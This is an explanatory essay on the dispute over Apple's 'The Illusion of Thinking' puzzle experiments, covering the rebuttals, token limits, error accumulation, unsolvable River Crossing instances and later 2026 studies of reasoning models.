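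The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best score, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. One of the 18 models had an 80-point gap between what it solved at least once and what it solved every time.

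Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get all four of a set of independent answers right only about 89% of the time. Models also fail more often on the exam than in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

The results support Bengio's concern about reliability more than his concern about reasoning. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and misreading a picture is different from failing to combine concepts. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text.

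Kelly and colleagues contrast these lapses with AI's recent work in mathematics, including Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. No model could have copied that proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. The best models of 2026 do more than replicate reasoning steps they have already seen, contrary to the 2024 suggestion, though they still make mistakes a child would avoid.

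## The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, eight months after *GSM-Symbolic*, Bengio and five colleagues moved from arithmetic problems to logic puzzles, and from ordinary language models to reasoning models. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models solve small puzzles well but fail completely once the puzzles pass a certain size. Critics soon found a real mistake in the paper and alleged several others with weaker support.

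### The experiment

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they distrusted mathematics benchmarks. People had scored higher on the 2025 AIME competition than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower, which suggested that the models had seen the older problems in training. With a puzzle, researchers can also raise the difficulty one piece at a time while the rules stay the same. They used four:

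- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
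- In Blocks World, the solver rebuilds stacks of blocks in a new order, moving only the top block of a stack.

Solution length grows fastest in Tower of Hanoi. A solver must move the *n* − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller disks onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the minimum for *n* disks is 2^n − 1.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but only on its final answers, because OpenAI hides the chain of thought. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. The models had no tools and had to list every move. A simulator then checked the list, and one illegal move meant failure.

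The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, their long chains of thought gave them an advantage. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero.

Claude with extended thinking solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with 5 disks (31 moves) and failed with 8 (255 moves). R1's accuracy was 18.2% with 8 disks and collapsed at 9. In River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, and typically made its first mistake at about the fourth.

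Two further findings surprised the researchers. Chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the point of collapse, even though they were well below the token limit. The models also collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had "fundamental limitations" and had not learned to solve problems in a general way.

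### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The most widely shared reply was Opus and Lawsen (2025), *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, often called the "Comment" after its subtitle. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The Comment argued that the models had reached the limit on the length of their answers, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, and that models did well if they could write a program instead of a list of moves.

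In *Anthropic fires back*, RCR Wireless first presented the rebuttal as Anthropic's own response, and later corrected the article. According to The Decoder, Lawsen then explained that he had meant the rebuttal as a joke and that it was full of errors. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen's account of how he learned that the joke had misfired. A researcher told him that real conference submissions were often of about the same quality, so his intended "obvious satire" did not look like satire.

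Opus and Lawsen made errors that are easy to find. They assumed that a model must write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would take about 5 × (2^n − 1)² tokens, and concluded that Claude and R1 would reach their token limits at seven or eight disks. But they misapplied the formula, which gives about 80,600 tokens for seven disks, over the limit. It gives about 325,000 for eight disks, yet R1 sometimes solved the eight-disk puzzle. Their reference to Apple's paper also has the wrong identification number, which belongs to DeepSeek's paper on R1.

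Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, called the Comment an "error-ridden joke" and declared Apple's result basically correct in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. But the Comment still contained at least one valid objection.

### Output length

A list of moves needs far fewer tokens than Opus and Lawsen supposed. The table compares the length of one complete list, at an assumed ten tokens per move, with the 64,000-token limit. The last column is for the argument about accumulated errors below.

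| Disks | Minimum moves | Tokens for one list | Share of limit | Chance of success at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% | 0.03% |

Claude failed at 8 disks, where one list takes up 4% of the limit. R1 collapsed at 9, where it takes up 8%. The prompt also told the models to write a full list for each solution they tried while thinking, but at these sizes the limit left room for ten lists. With 13 disks or more, the task was impossible. Marcus accepted in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that Apple should have dealt with the limit for the largest towers. Shojaee and colleagues later removed every tower of more than 12 disks.

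A subtler version of the objection is that the models chose to stop. Opus and Lawsen cited a replication in which a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long". Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, thought the shorter chains of thought showed good judgment because it made little sense to work through thousands of error-prone steps by hand.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move came early, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within roughly the first 100 of 1,023 with 10. A model that stops early produces an incomplete list, not an illegal move, so this is a good answer about the failures. It doesn't settle why the chains of thought became shorter, and Chan's explanation for that could still be right.

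An independent replication in Spain tested the length objection directly. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only the next few moves, repeating this from each new position until the model finished or made a mistake. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from 4 disks, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress. The study tested only one model, with ten trials per size, but its results make output length a poor explanation for the collapse.

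### Accumulated errors

Even if the task is split up, the model still has to get every move right. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of solving the puzzle is 0.999 raised to the number of moves. That is 77% with 8 disks but only 2% with 12. On a graph of accuracy against number of disks, this looks like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

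Apple's researchers tested one version of this idea. A language model normally draws its next token partly at random, so a long answer gives it many chances to draw a bad one. They set R1 to choose the most probable token every time. It still collapsed, and on Tower of Hanoi it collapsed one disk earlier than before. This rules out unlucky draws as the main cause, but not small errors in the model's calculations, which can make a wrong token the most probable one.

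Independent errors at a constant rate don't fit Apple's figures either. Claude's accuracy was near-perfect with 5 disks. If that means 95%, the same error rate per move would give 66% with 8 disks, but the actual figure was about zero. The error rate per move must have risen as the towers grew.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, explain how that could happen without any sudden loss of ability. In their account a transformer's attention is always slightly inaccurate. The inaccuracies build up over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. Because the inaccuracies tend to push the same way, the total grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate, *r*, and the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. With two directions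 it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*r*c²))

If *r* is set so that accuracy is 95% at 31 moves, the formula gives about 4% at 255 moves. This illustration isn't fitted to Apple's data, but it shows that a steady source of noise can make accuracy fall very steeply.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models, including R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, deviated in some and failed completely in one. The simpler formula, which assumes independent errors, fitted badly.

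A steep fall in accuracy is weak evidence that a model stops reasoning above a certain puzzle size, and much better evidence that it cannot carry out a long procedure exactly. Marcus already saw that inability as the damaging part, because a user can't know in advance which size will be too big.

### The impossible crossings

The objection to River Crossing is correct. With *k* seats in the boat, the puzzle has a solution only if *k* is at least 4 or the number of pairs is at most 2*k* − 1. Apple used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, so those with six or more pairs had no solution, and the researchers counted the models' failure to solve them as errors.

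In the later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues kept only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They explain that with six or more pairs the "optimal boat capacity" is four, which changes the structure of the puzzle, but they do not say directly that the puzzles they removed were impossible to solve. They also argue that the mistake does not affect their main finding, because most of the models were already failing at three pairs.

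The Spanish replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, which used only solvable puzzles, weakens that defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with any puzzle that used a two-seat boat, including the one with three pairs that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, so not all reasoning models share that failure. Gemini also solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. This takes 197 crossings but is fairly easy, because the solver just repeats the same pattern of sending two pairs across and bringing one back. The model did worst with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where very few sequences of crossings work.

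Claude made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only a few in River Crossing. Opus and Lawsen argued that this was because River Crossing requires a search, while Tower of Hanoi follows a simple rule. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the search is tiny at this size, since six people and a boat, each on one of two banks, allow at most 2^7 = 128 arrangements. They suspected instead that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training. This would support their view that models depend heavily on familiar patterns, but they had no direct evidence of what was in the training data.

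### Does a program count?

Opus and Lawsen reported that several models, when asked for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. They admitted that they had run too few trials for a firm result. Chan argued more broadly that a model that can explain the method and write the code understands the task in a practical sense, and that people use language models together with tools anyway.

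Apple's researchers replied that standard code for solving these puzzles is probably in the training data, so reproducing it reveals little. They compared the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, even though software could give the answer at once. Marcus made the same comparison and added that the success of code supports his case for combining neural networks with symbolic programs.

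Both sides have a point, because they are measuring different things. A program for Tower of Hanoi is too common in textbooks to be good evidence of original reasoning. But the models' failure to list the moves is not evidence that they lack the method. In Apple's experiment, supplying the algorithm did not help, as would be expected if the models already knew the method but failed to carry it out.

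Shojaee and colleagues repeated that experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no real improvement. However, the algorithm they supplied was a backtracking search, which tries possible moves and undoes those that don't lead to a solution. The model still had to find the solution, so this was a weaker test of following instructions than the Tower of Hanoi experiment.

### The charge about motive

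Some critics suggested that Apple published the paper to excuse its lag in AI. Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models Apple research finds* noted that the paper appeared days before Apple announced its own AI features. The podcast Brain Farts suggested that Apple was not "doing this for science", and Fudzilla's *Apple’s AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) linked the paper to Apple's lack of a working AI product. Tao of Mac (2025), a technology blog, dismissed the idea as a conspiracy theory.

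The charge rests on timing, and the group's earlier work counts against it. *GSM-Symbolic* came out in 2024, and in *LLMs don't do formal reasoning* Marcus compared its results on irrelevant clauses with those of a 2017 Stanford study. Bengio's 2022 talk on whether neural networks can reason is stronger evidence than *GSM-Symbolic*, because Apple was already behind in generative AI by late 2024. Even Chan, who disagreed with *The Illusion of Thinking*, placed it in a long line of research on the limits of these models in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. Apple may have welcomed the publicity, but that doesn't affect whether a model's moves were illegal.

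Other critics dismissed the paper as the work of an intern. Parshin Shojaee was a doctoral student on an internship at Apple, but she shared lead authorship with Iman Mirzadeh, who already had a doctorate.

### Broad readings and the proofs of 2026

Many readers drew much broader conclusions from the paper than that models fail at long puzzles. Marcus, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, wrote that systems unable to handle eight disks were not going to "solve physics". Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, cited it as part of the evidence that language models often violate logical consistency, and argued that researchers should describe what these models do as statistical inference, not reasoning.

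The researchers themselves encouraged broad readings. Mirzadeh said of the models that "their process is not logical and intelligent", according to TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test*. In a talk at NeurIPS on December 2, 2025, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar defended the work and distinguished reasoning from recall, tool use and acting as an agent. They said true reasoning includes solving novel problems, recombining partial results and generating new hypotheses, which they called "capabilities current systems largely lack".

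That judgment now looks wrong. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks, calling it a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" (quoted in Willison 2026). Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude, followed in November. Such a proof requires breaking a new problem into parts and combining partial results correctly over a very long argument, which is most of what Mirzadeh and Farajtabar said was missing.

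Højer's argument is partly about definitions, so no proof can refute it outright. But if reasoning requires guaranteed consistency, human mathematicians don't reason either.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about the narrower finding. Alpöge and Claude had a program that could check every step, so they could find and repair a faulty one. Apple's test allowed no such help, and one wrong move in 255 was enough to fail. A system can be very good at discovering mathematics and still be unreliable at copying out a long procedure.

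### Exact execution in newer models

Tests published in 2026 still find that accuracy drops sharply as puzzles get larger. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size.

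They take the abruptness as a sign that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, since genuine reasoning should get worse gradually. They also point out that a constant error rate per move would produce a sharp collapse in Tower of Hanoi, which weakens that inference. They define the threshold as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, and any declining curve has such a point. Their data are stronger evidence that the drops occur than that brittle shortcuts cause them.

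*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 on 21 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. The model solved none of the five hard examples in at least nine of the puzzles. In Galaxies, a puzzle about dividing a grid into symmetrical regions, it used about 21,000 tokens per attempt at the easy level but only 5,400 at the hard level, a drop similar to the one Apple reported. In other puzzles, such as Keen, token use kept rising as accuracy fell to zero. A score of zero does not necessarily show a limit on ability, since GPT-5 failed all five easy examples of Solo, a version of sudoku, but solved all five at the next level up.

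Other researchers now treat exact execution as an engineering problem. *LEAD* (2026) tests models on Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, giving them the best strategy in the prompt but no outside tools. One method it compares shows the model only the current position and asks for a single move, so earlier text cannot interfere. This resembles the inductive scratchpad that Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2024.

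None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so they do not show how many disks those models could handle without tools.
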